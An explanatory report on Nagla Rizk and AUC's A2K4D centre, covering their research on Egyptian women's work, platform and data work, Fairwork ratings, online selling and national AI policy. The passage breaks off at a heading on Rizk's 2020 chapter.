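# Nagla Rizk and A2K4D on AI, gender and the future of work in Egypt

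## What is A2K4D, and why does it study women, work and AI in Egypt?

The Access to Knowledge for Development Center (A2K4D) is a research centre in the business school of the American University in Cairo (AUC). Its researchers study how digital technology affects development and inequality in Egypt, the rest of the Middle East and North Africa (MENA), and Africa more widely. Nagla Rizk, a professor of economics at AUC, founded the centre and directs it. A2K4D celebrated its fifteenth anniversary in February 2025, which puts its founding in 2010. Rizk first came to AUC as an economics undergraduate in 1979, as Rabie recounts in *Celebrating 25 Years of Professor Nagla Rizk at AUC School of Business* (2022). She earned her doctorate at McMaster University in Canada and has since chaired AUC's economics department and served as an associate dean, according to her AUC faculty biography.

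The centre takes its name from an older debate about who may use knowledge. Supporters of "access to knowledge" argue that strict copyright, patents and closed data keep poorer countries from using information they need to develop. Much of A2K4D's earlier work belongs to that debate. American University in Cairo's *Our Publications* lists a 2015 paper by Rizk on copyright and revolutionary graffiti in Egypt and Tunisia, and a 2018 chapter on how Egypt's independent musicians share their work.

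A2K4D then turned to open data, which anyone may freely use. From 2015 to 2017 it led a regional project with Birzeit University in the West Bank and Al Akhawayn University in Morocco on producing and managing data, according to the American University in Cairo's *Current and Previous Research*. In 2016 it became the first MENA node of Open Data for Development, an international network. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder of research in poorer countries, was one of the network's founders.

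The centre also began to work on gender systematically through this data work. In its 2018 final report to IDRC, *Open Data for Development (OD4D) Node Middle East and North Africa (MENA)*, it named two obstacles: the region had little open data broken down by sex, and few women held decision-making positions on data. In response, it set up a regional research group on gender and data. This matters for AI because developers train AI systems on existing records, and a woman who works without a contract appears in few of them. According to A+ Alliance's *Middle East and North Africa Hub*, speakers at a February 2023 webinar, which A2K4D hosted as the regional hub of a feminist AI research network, said that national statistics often miss women in the informal economy.

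Rizk also studied new kinds of work over the same years. She surveyed Uber drivers in Cairo for a 2017 paper, and in 2018 she and her colleagues Nancy Salem and Nadine Weheba published an analysis of ride-sharing and gender. These were early studies of platform work (also called gig work), in which an app or website assigns paid tasks such as driving, delivery, cleaning or tutoring. A2K4D later rated Egyptian platforms for Fairwork, an international project on working conditions, and interviewed women who sell goods through social media. In 2021 Rizk and Ayman Ismail wrote a study of AI and the future of work in Egypt with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, to advise Egypt's Ministry of Manpower.

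### Rizk's part in Egypt's AI policy

Rizk has also worked for the government on technology policy. Her team drafted a national strategy for free and open-source software at the communications ministry's request, and she was the knowledge-economy expert for Vision 2030, Egypt's development strategy.

Rizk's role in AI policy dates from 2019, when two ministries produced Egypt's first national AI strategy and, in November, the cabinet approved the creation of a National Council for Artificial Intelligence. In her biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she describes herself as a major contributor to the 2019 strategy. The council built on that text for the *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021), where it listed her as one of twelve main contributors, most of them officials, engineers and computer scientists. She was also a member of the council's technical secretariat, which works alongside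 its government representatives. She has probably left that post. Her AUC biography still lists her as a member, but in her Harvard biography she writes that she "served" on the secretariat. The Harvard biography is likely to be more current because it mentions her work on a 2026 index.

It is hard to tell which passages of the strategy Rizk influenced. The council promised to use AI to include marginalised people and named rising unemployment as the technology's most notable risk. For its main initiatives in the first phase, from 2020 to 2022, it set targets for pilot projects, startups, university courses and trained graduates. None concerned women's employment or informal workers, the subjects of much of A2K4D's fieldwork.

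### Women in the Egyptian labour market

Few Egyptian women have paid jobs, and even fewer have secure ones. The labour force participation rate is the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one. OECD's *Women's Economic Empowerment in Egypt* compiles the main estimates for women. For 2024, the ILO put the rate at 16.5% and CAPMAS, Egypt's national statistics agency, put it at 16.9%. Unlike the CAPMAS figure, the ILO's is a modelled estimate, which the OECD took from the ILO database in August 2024, before the year was over. The wording of survey questions can also affect whether an interviewer counts a woman who sells food from her kitchen as employed or as a housewife.

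Informal work raises similar measurement problems. The term covers paid work without a registered business, a contract or social insurance, including street trading, domestic service and unregistered jobs inside registered firms. The table gives estimates from the ILO and CAPMAS, and figures the OECD takes from a 2024 study of Egyptian employment by Assaad and Mahmoud.

| Measure | Year | Women | Men | Origin of the figure |
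|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation, age 15 and over | 2024 | 16.5% | 71.3% | ILO |
| Labour force participation | 2024 | 16.9% | 70.3% | CAPMAS |
| Unemployment, as a share of the labour force | 2024 | about 18% | just under 5% | ILO |
| Informal employment, as a share of workers | 2023 | 62% | 73% | ILO |
| Informal employment, as a share of workers | 2023 | 57% | 66.9% | CAPMAS |
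| Public-sector jobs, as a share of workers | 2023 | 38% | 18% | Assaad and Mahmoud |

The gap in labour force participation between men and women in Egypt is almost 55 percentage points, compared with 15 across OECD countries, and it has been widening. Women's participation was 23% in 2010. It began to fall long before today's AI tools existed, so AI can at most have added to the decline.

About 5 in every 100 adult women in Egypt have a formal job, compared with about 18 in every 100 men. These are rough estimates that combine the ILO's rates for participation, unemployment and informality, using figures from both 2023 and 2024. The rows on informality don't show this gap because they leave out everyone without a job. Among people who work, a larger share of men than women are informal.

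Government employment has long been the main route to a good job for educated women, because it comes with benefits that private employers often do not offer. Public-sector employment declined between 2018 and 2023, which affected women more than men because so many working women depend on it. Formal private employment also fell slightly for women over those years, though not for men. Self-employment, meanwhile, grew from 12% to 18% of working women. The figures do not show how many of the newly self-employed found customers online, which is one reason A2K4D interviewed women who find customers that way.

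Unpaid care is the other large constraint. The OECD attributes the particularly low participation of married and less educated women mainly to family care responsibilities. About a third of employed women worked part-time in 2023, compared with 13% of men, but formal private employers offer few part-time posts and private-sector hours are generally long. For a woman who looks after children, the only paid work that fits her day may therefore be informal, such as selling from home or perhaps some app-based work. Aggregate statistics cannot show whether such work is an opportunity or a last resort.

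Egyptian law has moved some way towards equal treatment. A labour law passed in 2025 bans discrimination against women in hiring, promotion and pay, but it does not cover domestic workers, who number around half a million. Even so, official expectations for women's participation in the labour force have fallen. In 2017 the government set a target of 35% by 2030, but its 2024 projections put the figure at between 17% and 19.6%.

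### Who paid for the research

A2K4D's largest identifiable grants of recent years came from IDRC and mainly concerned the governance of AI and data. The first, project 109725, was worth CAD 1,749,700 over 30 months and covered Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine and Tunisia. Its aims, set out in IDRC's *Governing responsible artificial intelligence and data*, were to build knowledge about responsible AI, connect experts across the region and influence policy. "Responsible AI" is a loose term for AI developed and used with attention to fairness, privacy and accountability. The project's rationale includes women among the groups harmed by uneven digital change, but studying their working lives was not one of its stated aims.

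A2K4D appears to have led this project, with Birzeit University as its main partner. The clearest source for this is *A2K4D's MENA Observatory on Responsible AI Pioneers Ethical AI in the Region* (2025), published by A2K4D's own university, the American University in Cairo. The three reports that IDRC features make A2K4D's lead a little less certain, because all are by Marwan Tarazi of Birzeit, who wrote one of them with Rania Qasim and the A2K4D team. His prominence probably reflects Birzeit's earlier work with IDRC. According to Birzeit University's *Catalyzing the Creation of a Data Ecosystem*, its Center for Continuing Education joined A2K4D's IDRC-funded work on open data in 2015 and became that programme's regional hub in 2018. Both institutions had therefore run a regional data network for IDRC by the time of the AI project. Tarazi's authorship would also fit with the two sharing the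 leadership.

The MENA Observatory on Responsible AI grew out of this partnership. It is an online centre that collects research from the region in a database in English and Arabic, holds webinars and tries to bring researchers and policymakers together. Sources differ on when it launched. American University in Cairo's *Access to Knowledge for Development* (2025), written for A2K4D's anniversary, gives the date as 2023. The university's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Platform Work* (2024), a report of a workshop on 4 February 2024, presents the launch as part of that day's programme and adds that the team had been developing the platform "for the past few years". The workshop report was written closest to the event, and *MENA Observatory on Responsible AI*, from Open AIR, a research network to which A2K4D belongs, also gives February 2024. Most likely, the Observatory existed as a project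 in 2023 and opened to the public the following February.

IDRC has also given the Observatory its own grant, project 110446, worth CAD 1,199,000 over 36 months. IDRC's *MENA AI Observatory* describes plans for in-depth studies of responsible AI, training for policymakers and a regional network. In 2025 the Observatory was one of 50 projects selected from 770 submissions for the AI Action Summit in Paris. AUC saw this as a sign of the Observatory's effectiveness, although selection is weak evidence that any policy or workplace has changed. In November 2025 the Observatory launched a competition to encourage small Egyptian companies to build or use AI responsibly.

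Other funders paid for much of the research on work. The Ford Foundation gave A2K4D $500,000 for January 2022 to March 2025 to study how technology affects inequality and the future of work in Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia. According to the American University in Cairo, Ford supported a project called "New Work, Data and Inclusion in the Digital Economy", whose subjects included the difficulties of platform workers. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation with ties to the Social Democratic Party, supported the research on women who sell online.

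IDRC also funded gender projects through the feminist AI network, including a prototype AI tutor for community schools in Upper Egypt. It supported a study of technology regulation in Africa as well. Rizk and Schonwetter (2024) drew on that study in *Governance of Data and Data driven Technology*, which deals partly with platform work. Still, the bulk of the IDRC grants went to AI governance, and their size is a poor guide to how much evidence A2K4D has gathered from workers. Its studies of online sellers and app-based work are a better guide, including the Fairwork ratings, which A2K4D produced as the Egyptian partner of a project at the Oxford Internet Institute.

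## What did the studies of app-based work find?

A2K4D's research on app-based jobs began with Uber, which reached Egypt in 2014. In a 2017 survey, Rizk examined who the company's drivers were and how and why they used the app, according to Business Forward, a publication of AUC's business school. Rizk, Salem and Weheba later summarised the results in a chapter on ride-hailing and gender in *Urban Transport in the Sharing Economy Era* (2018), published by the Argentine policy institute CIPPEC. Rizk found that, in a weak economy, Uber gave young, educated men a better opportunity than informal work. Drivers liked the flexible hours and the name of a reputable international company. Drivers in Egypt and France were more likely than those in the United States to have Uber as their main source of income. Because many planned to stay, Rizk concluded that Uber seemed to offer "more long-term, sustainable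 work" in these countries.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Drivers may depend on one app because the work is steady or because they have no alternative, and a survey of current drivers misses those who have quit. Later events also count against it. In 2020 Uber suspended a number of Egyptian drivers, who tried and failed to sue. Amr Adly, a political economist at AUC, told Worldcrunch that the early optimism about Uber "was premature". A former executive at Careem, a Dubai-based rival that Uber had bought, blamed the sudden terminations on the loss of competition.

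Before the paper came out, Rizk also held a public conversation with David Plouffe, Uber's chief adviser, on technology and the future of work. Think Marketing's *Uber Egypt 2016* lists it among the company's highlights of that year. The event gave them shared publicity, but it does not show that Uber paid for the survey or influenced its results.

### Women who drive for Uber and Careem

Only about 100 of Uber's 150,000 drivers in Egypt were women when Rizk, Salem and Weheba began their 2018 study. Uber and Careem each sent out a call for participants, and 19 women took part, split between two focus groups at AUC's downtown campus. The companies neither helped write the questions nor paid the women. The researchers also held six interviews with passengers, two with drivers from the focus groups and two with company representatives. The focus group sample was large for such a small population,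 but recruiting through the companies may have favoured women on good terms with them.

Most of the women drove because they needed the money. Some had lost jobs in sales or tourism after the 2011 uprising, and others had lost a husband's income. Nearly all owned a car or a share in a family one, and wanted to earn something from it. They praised the flexibility of the work, and many fitted their driving around childcare or a curfew set by their husbands. But women who set themselves a fixed number of hours usually drove 10 to 14 a day.

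The researchers reported an overall positive effect on livelihoods, but they did not ask for details of income, so this finding rests on the women's own judgement. Some women said that advertisements of earnings up to EGP 15,000 had misled them. The IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, has better figures, drawn from Uber's data and a survey of more than 11,000 drivers and riders in six countries. According to the CIPPEC chapter, the IFC found that women in Egypt made a 38% profit from driving for Uber, compared with 49% for men, perhaps because women chose their trips more selectively. Daily News Egypt's *25% of female Uber drivers were previously unemployed in Egypt* reports that a quarter of the women had previously been unemployed.

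Families often objected to the work. One woman's husband left her over it, and another woman hid her job from her daughter for more than a year. Relatives tended to talk about danger, but at least one driver thought her relatives feared the stigma more than harassment. Several families accepted the work once it brought in money.

One driver reported physical harassment and another said a drunk passenger had hit her. Both felt that the company had done too little. Uber's representative said a dedicated safety team responded within three minutes. The drivers took some comfort from GPS tracking but little from passenger ratings, which some drivers used to punish customers who paid by card when the drivers needed cash. They also resented having to submit a criminal record when passengers faced no similar check. Many relied on each other instead, sharing their locations through WhatsApp and other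 apps. When one woman was alone with a drunk passenger late at night, male colleagues drove out to help her.

The six passengers, all graduates aged 24 to 28, had no hesitation about riding with a woman driver. They preferred the apps to taxis partly because they could share their location. But in Egyptian Streets' *Unsafe Journeys* (2024), a 24-year-old designer describes jumping out of a car after the driver turned off her route towards a cemetery. The magazine interviewed only four women, too few to measure the risk, but her case shows that tracking does not stop a driver from leaving the route. The Cairo Review's *Empowering Women to Ride?* reports that 44% of women riders in the IFC survey said they would be more likely to use Uber if they could choose a woman driver. With so few women driving in Egypt, Uber could hardly have met that demand there.

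### How Fairwork scores a platform

The early studies recorded what drivers thought of their work. In January 2021 A2K4D, as Fairwork's Egyptian team, began to assess the companies. Fairwork scores each company from 0 to 10, with up to two points for each of five principles. A company can earn the second point for a principle only if it has earned the first.

The team first reviews contracts, published policies and the apps. It then asks managers for interviews and documents, and interviews 6 to 10 workers per platform (5 to 10 in the first round) to check whether the policies exist in practice. The team proposes scores, and reviewers from Fairwork's central team and other countries score the same evidence independently. After the reviewers agree on a result, the platform can submit further evidence before publication.

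A missing point means that Fairwork did not find enough evidence to award it, which does not prove bad conduct. A company that refuses to cooperate may therefore score lower than one with the same conduct that hands over its documents. Fairwork acknowledges in its 2022/23 report that its worker interviews are not a representative sample. The table shows how many of the ten platforms in that round earned each point.

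| Principle | First point | Platforms | Second point | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Minimum wage after costs | 8 | Living wage after costs | 1 |
| Conditions | Protection from the risks of the job | 7 | Safe conditions and a safety net | 1 |
| Contracts | Clear and accessible terms | 5 | No unfair terms | 0 |
| Management | A way to appeal decisions | 5 | Equal treatment | 4 |
| Representation | A collective voice for workers | 2 | Support for democratic governance | 0 |

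### What the Egyptian scores show

The first round, published as Fairwork (2021), covered seven platforms. The second dropped one of them, the courier service Mongez, and added four.

| Platform | Service | 2021 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orcas | Tutoring | 4 | 6 |
| Mrsool | Delivery | 4 | 6 |
| Breadfast | Grocery delivery | – | 6 |
| FilKhedma | Cleaning and home repairs | 5 | 5 |
| Talabat | Delivery | 1 | 4 |
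| Uber | Ride-hailing | 1 | 3 |
| Swvl | Bus booking | 3 | 1 |
| Taskty | Domestic services | – | 1 |
| Elmenus | Food delivery | – | 1 |
| inDrive | Ride-hailing | – | 0 |
| Mongez | Delivery | 1 | – |

In 2021, Uber earned one point, for safety policies that included accident insurance. In the later round it kept that point and gained two more, for pay at or above the minimum wage and for clear contract terms, as Fairwork's *Uber (Egypt)* also shows. It earned no points for management or representation in either round. A 61-year-old woman who had driven for Uber for six years told the team that a passenger's complaint brought her a deactivation warning she could not appeal, while her own complaints had no effect. When two people robbed her at knifepoint in her car, she said, the company asked only whether a passenger had been with her.

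Swvl's fall is harder to interpret. In 2021 Fairwork found evidence that Swvl's workers earned the minimum wage and a living wage and had clear contracts, but in 2022/23 it found evidence only that they earned the minimum wage. Between the rounds, Fairwork's estimate of a living wage rose by 44%, from EGP 3,500 to EGP 5,045 a month, while the legal minimum used in the ratings rose by 20%, from EGP 2,000 to EGP 2,400. Swvl could therefore have lost its living-wage point without cutting anyone's pay. In the second round, only Orcas showed that its workers earned a living wage.

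The minimum-wage point is supposed to account for fuel, maintenance and unpaid waiting time. These costs vary widely among couriers and drivers, and a handful of interviews may miss the worst cases. In April 2022, when 12,000 Talabat riders went on strike over pay, a courier told the news agency AFP that he might end a bad day with EGP 30 or 40 after costs, as Daily Sabah reported. The weekly minimum of EGP 554 is about EGP 92 a day over a six-day week.

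### Women and domestic workers in the ratings

Fairwork does not score platforms separately for women and men. Its ratings include the most information about women in their coverage of domestic work. The clearest protection for women is a FilKhedma rule that lets them refuse jobs in the homes of men who live alone.

A platform can win Fairwork's point for equal treatment even if women gain access mainly to its lower-paid work. FilKhedma won the point in 2021, when Fairwork credited it with including women by offering cleaning jobs, since men do most of the repair work. But its cleaners earned about EGP 61 an hour after costs, little more than a third of the EGP 169 its maintenance workers earned.

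A right to refuse jobs also protects workers less if platforms penalise them for using it. In the second round, the team interviewed two women who cleaned for the same domestic work platform, which Fairwork does not name. Nada, 32, said the platform had deactivated her for turning down jobs during her university exams. Mona, 40, a divorced mother of four, expected a small flat but arrived at a large one that had been shut up for months. When she objected, the customer threatened to accuse her of stealing a diamond ring, so she cleaned the flat for the price of a small one. She rarely complained to the platform because she believed that complaints had lost her jobs. Both women planned to continue because they needed the income.

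### Did the research improve working conditions?

The team believes its research has helped improve working conditions on the platforms. Fairwork calls the impact of the second round "remarkable", and Rizk writes on Fairwork's Egypt page that the work contributes to the "continuous betterment of working conditions". The reports list three changes by platforms in 2021 and ten in 2022/23.

Some of these changes came from the review. Breadfast added a data protection policy and an anti-discrimination statement after talks with the team, and these earned it two of its six points. Mrsool adopted an anti-discrimination policy and replaced Saudi law with Egyptian law in its terms. Orcas made a tutor an administrator of its Facebook group for tutors and declared that it would recognise an independent body of freelancers.

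Most of the changes, however, are written promises, and nobody measured whether pay, accidents or dismissals changed afterwards. The team also had a stake in the result, because it advised the companies whose scores it proposed. The outside reviewers could check the evidence for a policy, but not its effect.

The more substantial gains had other causes. Fairwork itself attributes the higher scores of Mrsool and Talabat largely to their work with Egypt's Ministry of Social Solidarity. Mrsool and the ministry launched the "Your Road is Safe" scheme in August 2022, and Talabat joined that December, eight months after its riders' strike. The scheme offers couriers insurance for old age, injury and death, along with helmets, training and rest stops. The evidence that Fairwork influenced the platforms is therefore good for written policies but weak for material conditions.

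The 2022/23 round also appears to be the latest, since Fairwork's Egypt page listed nothing newer in August 2026. The round's pay results are out of date because the minimum wage had reached EGP 7,000 a month by 2025.

### Data workers, whom the ratings leave out

A2K4D's ratings cover only work that people do in a particular place. They leave out data work, the small online tasks, such as labelling images or judging search results, that companies use to train and test AI. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) studied the people who do these tasks. Myriam Raymond, a management researcher at the University of Angers in France, has also written a conference paper with Rizk on how platforms pay Egyptian data workers.

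Raymond's team posted an Arabic survey as a task on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, between May and September 2024. It received 639 complete and 308 partial responses, and the researchers followed up with ten small focus groups. The survey reached only people active on those platforms, so the sample may not represent all Egyptian data workers. Three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and 60% had a science or technical degree. Nearly half had another job.

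Respondents earned an average of EGP 2,793 (about $59) a month from platforms, well below the minimum wage, but they worked only 12.3 hours a week on average. Their hourly pay of $1.22 was slightly above the $1.01 that the report gives as Egypt's average. The larger problems were too little work and unreliable income. Almost half had earned less than $30 in the previous month. Workers also had trouble withdrawing their pay. One said they waited 39 days for Clickworker to release a payment to PayPal, and 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to receive their pay.

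About 24% of respondents were women. Raymond and colleagues link the male majority to cultural barriers, worries about online safety and weak legal protection. Yet women make up about a fifth of Egypt's labour force, so their share of data work is not low by national standards. It is also far higher than their share of Uber drivers.

Women earned an average of $49 in the period surveyed and men $54, a gap of about 9%. Women also worked about 9% fewer hours (11.5 a week against 12.7), so hourly pay may have been nearly equal. But these hours may not include all the time people spent looking for tasks, and 51% of women checked for new work more than once a day, compared with 38% of men. Among women, 21% had no other job, compared with 10% of men, so more women had no other pay when tasks ran out.

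### What the law gives platform workers

A platform worker's protection under Egyptian law depends largely on whether the law treats her as an employee. Breadfast gives its riders employment contracts and a monthly salary, so it registers them for social insurance automatically. Most platforms treat their workers as independent contractors, whom the 2003 labour law did not cover.

Ride-hailing drivers have more legal recognition than most app-based workers. A 2018 law requires them to be registered for social insurance, though Fairwork's first report says the drivers must pay for it and the second says the companies must. Drivers must also buy an annual licence for EGP 2,000 and pay 25% more tax than taxi drivers. The law evidently does not guarantee good conditions, since Uber scored 3 and inDrive 0 in Fairwork's second round.

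The general social insurance law of 2019 extended cover to some irregular workers, including domestic workers, but only in occupations that the authorities list. Platform work was not on the list when Fairwork reviewed the law. Adding it would quickly fix part of the problem, but the researchers think the deeper problem is that the law insures people only as workers, when it could cover everyone.

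Egypt's new labour law, Law 14 of 2025, changes little for these workers. According to Raymond and colleagues, it creates a national fund for irregular workers, which may cover some app-based workers. The law does not mention digital platforms, even in its provisions on "new forms of work", and it leaves open whether their workers are employees. It also does not regulate how platforms pay workers or use algorithms to manage them. The law does not cover Egyptians who work for foreign platforms, as many data workers do.

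## What did the studies of women selling online find?

Women who sell through social media typically make or buy goods at home, such as cooked meals or jewellery, and advertise them on Facebook or Instagram. Customers order by message, often on WhatsApp, and the seller arranges payment and delivery herself. No platform assigns her tasks or sets her pay. *What's Cooking?*, Laila Mourad's (2026) doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, opens with a composite portrait of a food seller's day in Cairo. The woman sends her children to school, checks her WhatsApp groups and cooks her customers' orders, with an extra batch for the family's dinner. She asks her husband to deliver a last-minute order, and a cousin in her home town finds her meat at wholesale prices.

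A2K4D calls women like her informal digital entrepreneurs. The American University in Cairo describes their trade, also known as social commerce, as "a new form of work". Women sold food and crafts from home long before Facebook, so the new part is mainly how they find customers. A2K4D says in *Women and Work in Egypt's Informal Digital Economy*, its notice for the launch of the first study, that Covid-19 sped up the move online and led women to start very small internet businesses. Some makers of handmade goods later told the researchers that before the pandemic they had thought the most important skills were finding good workshops, materials and craftsmen. During and after it, they realised they also had to know how to sell on social media.

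### The thirty interviews

For the first study, in 2021 and 2022, A2K4D interviewed thirty women who ran very small businesses through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers prepared their main questions but could follow up on whatever a woman raised. A2K4D and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung foundation published a policy brief on the results in 2023. Rizk and her colleague Nagham ElHoussamy summarise that brief in their follow-up, *Women Informal Digital Entrepreneurs in Egypt*, an undated Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung brief that cites sources from as late as March 2025.

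Rizk and ElHoussamy attribute the appeal of this work mainly to its flexibility, which lets a woman earn money around her unpaid care work. They cite a 2017 estimate that working women in Egypt spent almost 69 hours a week on paid and unpaid work combined, compared with about 54 for working men. But this explanation draws on research into self-employment in general, and they do not report how many of the thirty women gave care as their reason. Money and flexible hours may not be the only motives, since the food sellers Mourad interviewed also valued *kayan* (roughly, a sense of being someone in one's own right) and *istiqlal* (independence).

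The four groups of recommendations in the 2023 brief suggest what the obstacles were. A2K4D asked the government to simplify the procedures for registering a business and make legal and tax requirements easier to understand. It wanted an existing government project against gender stereotypes to promote women's safety online. It also called for courses designed for online sellers, along with mentors and support networks. Finally, it proposed subsidies for digital tools and better use of public platforms and online marketplaces.

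### The skills that sellers asked for

A2K4D chose skills, one of the four themes, for its follow-up. On 3 November 2024 it brought together 24 women entrepreneurs from two sources. One was "I Make This", a Facebook page whose founder had spoken at an A2K4D webinar in January 2022, according to A2K4D's *Events*. The other was Qodwa-Tech, a digital skills scheme that the communications ministry has overseen since 2019, according to Hassan (2024) in *Towards an Inclusive Digital Economy for Girls and Women*. Women from a state training scheme may be keener on courses than other sellers, and the least connected sellers were unlikely to hear of the event.

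The women wanted help with social media marketing above all. They could make good products but struggled to sell them, partly because platforms kept changing the algorithms that decide who sees a post. They also asked for training in online security and market research. Many did not know how to track their stock and costs, which made it hard to set profitable prices. Some wanted to learn how to pitch to investors.

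Limited English was another obstacle. Facebook gives page owners statistics on their viewers, but participants said these were only in English. Sellers who could not read them had trouble spotting trends or choosing whom to target. The same women could make little use of free online courses in English. An Arabic version of the statistics would solve the first problem more directly than teaching every seller English, but Rizk and ElHoussamy do not propose asking Facebook's owner, Meta, for one.

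On 24 November, A2K4D held a second focus group, with 16 participants. They included staff from AUC, Amazon and the Vodafone Egypt Foundation, founders of training platforms and a member of parliament. Only two were sellers, both from the first group. The participants argued that courses designed for a specific trade work better than general ones, and that a computing teacher should plan a course for craftswomen together with a craftswoman. They wanted organisers to assess each woman's needs first, because some women enrol in every free course, which takes up their time. They also recommended following up with graduates, for example to find out whether a woman who took a course on exporting went on to export anything.

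From these discussions Rizk and ElHoussamy developed three proposals:

- **Digital skills:** a pilot course for women in a single trade, such as crafts or home-cooked food, with a needs assessment beforehand and follow-up afterwards.
- **Business skills:** a practice version of the television show *Shark Tank*, in which women learn through theatre and role play to pitch to investors, and judges give them feedback and mentoring.
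- **English:** wider use of "Road to College", AUC's free online course, which learners take at their own pace.

The English course already existed, and the authors acknowledge that its videos need a reliable internet connection. They give no budget or timetable for the other two. A2K4D does not appear to have piloted or evaluated any of the three for online sellers, so their effect is unknown. Many people in the second group, including AUC's own staff, provide or fund training, so it is not surprising that the group favoured more training.

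### How many women sell online?

Thirty interviews and two focus groups can reveal problems that nobody had thought to ask about, but measuring how common those problems are requires a nationally representative sample. The best available comes from the Egypt Labor Market Panel Survey, which covered the country in 2012, 2018 and 2023, among other years. Yasser, Selwaness and Poggi used the survey for their 2025 paper, *The Use of Information and Communication Technology in the Workplace in Egypt*, on which Rizk commented.

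In 2023, 24% of employed women used a computer or the internet for work, compared with 20% of men. The difference is mostly because so many working women have government jobs, where computers are common. The table shows the share of people running their own businesses who used the internet for work, which is more relevant to A2K4D's research. "Employers" are business owners with paid staff.

| Group | 2012 | 2018 | 2023 |
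|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed women | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Self-employed men | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Women employers | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Men employers | 6% | 12% | 22% |

Among self-employed women, the whole increase came after 2018, which fits A2K4D's account of the pandemic, although smartphones also spread in those years. Not all of the women were selling goods. Among women who worked for themselves or employed others, internet use was most common in education, at 26%, probably because many gave private lessons.

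Self-employed women made up 18% of working women in 2023, so the tenth of them who used the internet for work were roughly 2% of all working women. The true share could well be higher, because for people who did not use a computer at work, the researchers relied on a question about their three main uses of the internet. A woman who sold cakes on WhatsApp but mentioned only chatting, news and entertainment would not be counted.

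The survey's estimate of platform work is lower still. Only 60 of 17,755 workers, or 0.4%, had found work in their main job through an app or digital platform, which would be about 117,000 people nationally. Of these platform workers, 53% used Uber. Yasser and colleagues write that their definition also covers people who sell through social media, but the main survey question gave Uber, Upwork and similar companies as examples. A woman selling through a Facebook page might not have recognised her work in that question. They also warn that the survey may miss platform workers who are rarely at home or work only now and then. With so few cases, they could not analyse hours or pay.

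Asking more directly can produce a much larger number. In surveys of 7,000 adults outside Egypt in June 2025, the research organisation Caribou found that about one in six working-age women used WhatsApp to support their livelihoods. That figure includes uses other than selling, and the share in Egypt may be different. Still, it suggests that the next Egyptian survey should include a specific question about whether women sell through Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

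The panel survey also gives some evidence on whether a lack of skills holds women back. Only 5% of self-employed people rated their computer skills as strong or very strong, which supports A2K4D's case for training. Yet 23% of unemployed women gave themselves that rating, compared with 13% of employed women. Yasser and colleagues think that many of these educated women are waiting for formal jobs, which have become scarcer. Such women lack suitable jobs more than skills. A2K4D's courses could still help, because someone who can use a spreadsheet may not know how to market a product, but the figures suggest that training alone will not do much for women's employment.

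Home-based app work doesn't seem to be popular either. Among unemployed people in the survey, 77% said they would accept a government job, but only 11% would accept home-based gig work, the least popular of 17 options. These figures combine women and men, and the options did not include running one's own Facebook shop.

### The dispute over registration and training

Mourad spent six months with 25 women who cooked and sold food from home in Greater Cairo. The fieldwork took place in 2022 and 2023, according to her earlier article, *The "Daily Digital"* (2025). She argues that policymakers increasingly try to empower women by bringing them further into the market, through registration, entrepreneurship, training and access to digital finance. She is sceptical of this approach because she thinks it overlooks what the women already know and how closely their businesses depend on their households.

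The sellers she studied learned to cook from older relatives, improved through practice and exchanged knowledge with other women. They found many of their customers through people they knew. Their main problems were inflation, irregular demand, exhaustion and exclusion from formal support. To cope, they kept their costs low, planned their deliveries and saved through *gam'eyas*, informal clubs whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the pot.

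Mourad argues that selling from home opens paid work to more women, but often only if they still meet the expectations of a good wife and mother. Because the work takes place in the kitchen, others may not see it as work.

She criticizes global development institutions and the policies they promote. She does not mention A2K4D in her abstract or initial statement of the problem, so her dissertation is better read as a challenge to a type of advice than as a reply to Rizk. The two groups of women also differ. A2K4D's follow-up drew on a crafts page and a training scheme, where women are probably more likely to want to expand than home cooks in general. Some of these women asked to learn how to negotiate with investors, and a policy that overlooked them would also be ignoring what women say they want.

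A more pointed criticism comes from Nada Elbohi, who manages the socioeconomic justice programme at the Egypt office of Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, which funds A2K4D. In *Is the solution to Egyptian women's plight more work?* (2026), published by the foundation, she argues that online gigs leave women's care work unchanged while companies such as Meta profit from what the women post. She would prefer universal basic services, care cooperatives and a fairer division of work at home. She does not mention A2K4D's studies either, and the foundation notes that the views it publishes are not necessarily its own. Her account of sellers' lives comes from discussion groups, so it has the same limits as A2K4D's evidence.

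Participants in the second focus group said that donors and banks prefer registered businesses, which leaves informal sellers with only small opportunities. Rizk and ElHoussamy suggest that good training for registered businesses might encourage others to register, but they also propose schemes that do not require registration. Such schemes are safer for a woman who sells a few meals a week, because registration could bring her taxes and paperwork before it brought her a loan. It is not yet known whether registration raises sellers' incomes. To find out, researchers would have to follow women who register and compare them with similar women who do not.

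A2K4D also describes women's "double shift" of paid and unpaid work, and recommends that training programmes keep fees low, offer flexible hours and provide childcare. *Child Care Subsidies and Employment Services in Egypt* (Caria, Crepon and colleagues, 2024) reports on an experiment with childcare vouchers and help with finding a job. At the start, 40% of the women without work wanted a job, and 46% of those who wanted one named childcare as the main barrier. Yet none of A2K4D's three proposed programmes includes childcare. The self-paced English course comes closest to meeting the need, because mothers can pause the videos to look after their children.

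## What does Rizk expect AI to do to jobs and inequality?

Rizk expects AI to widen inequality in the Middle East and North Africa unless governments change their policies. She made this argument in a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and has restated it several times since. She focuses more on who is in a position to gain from AI than on job losses.

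### The argument of the 2020 chapter

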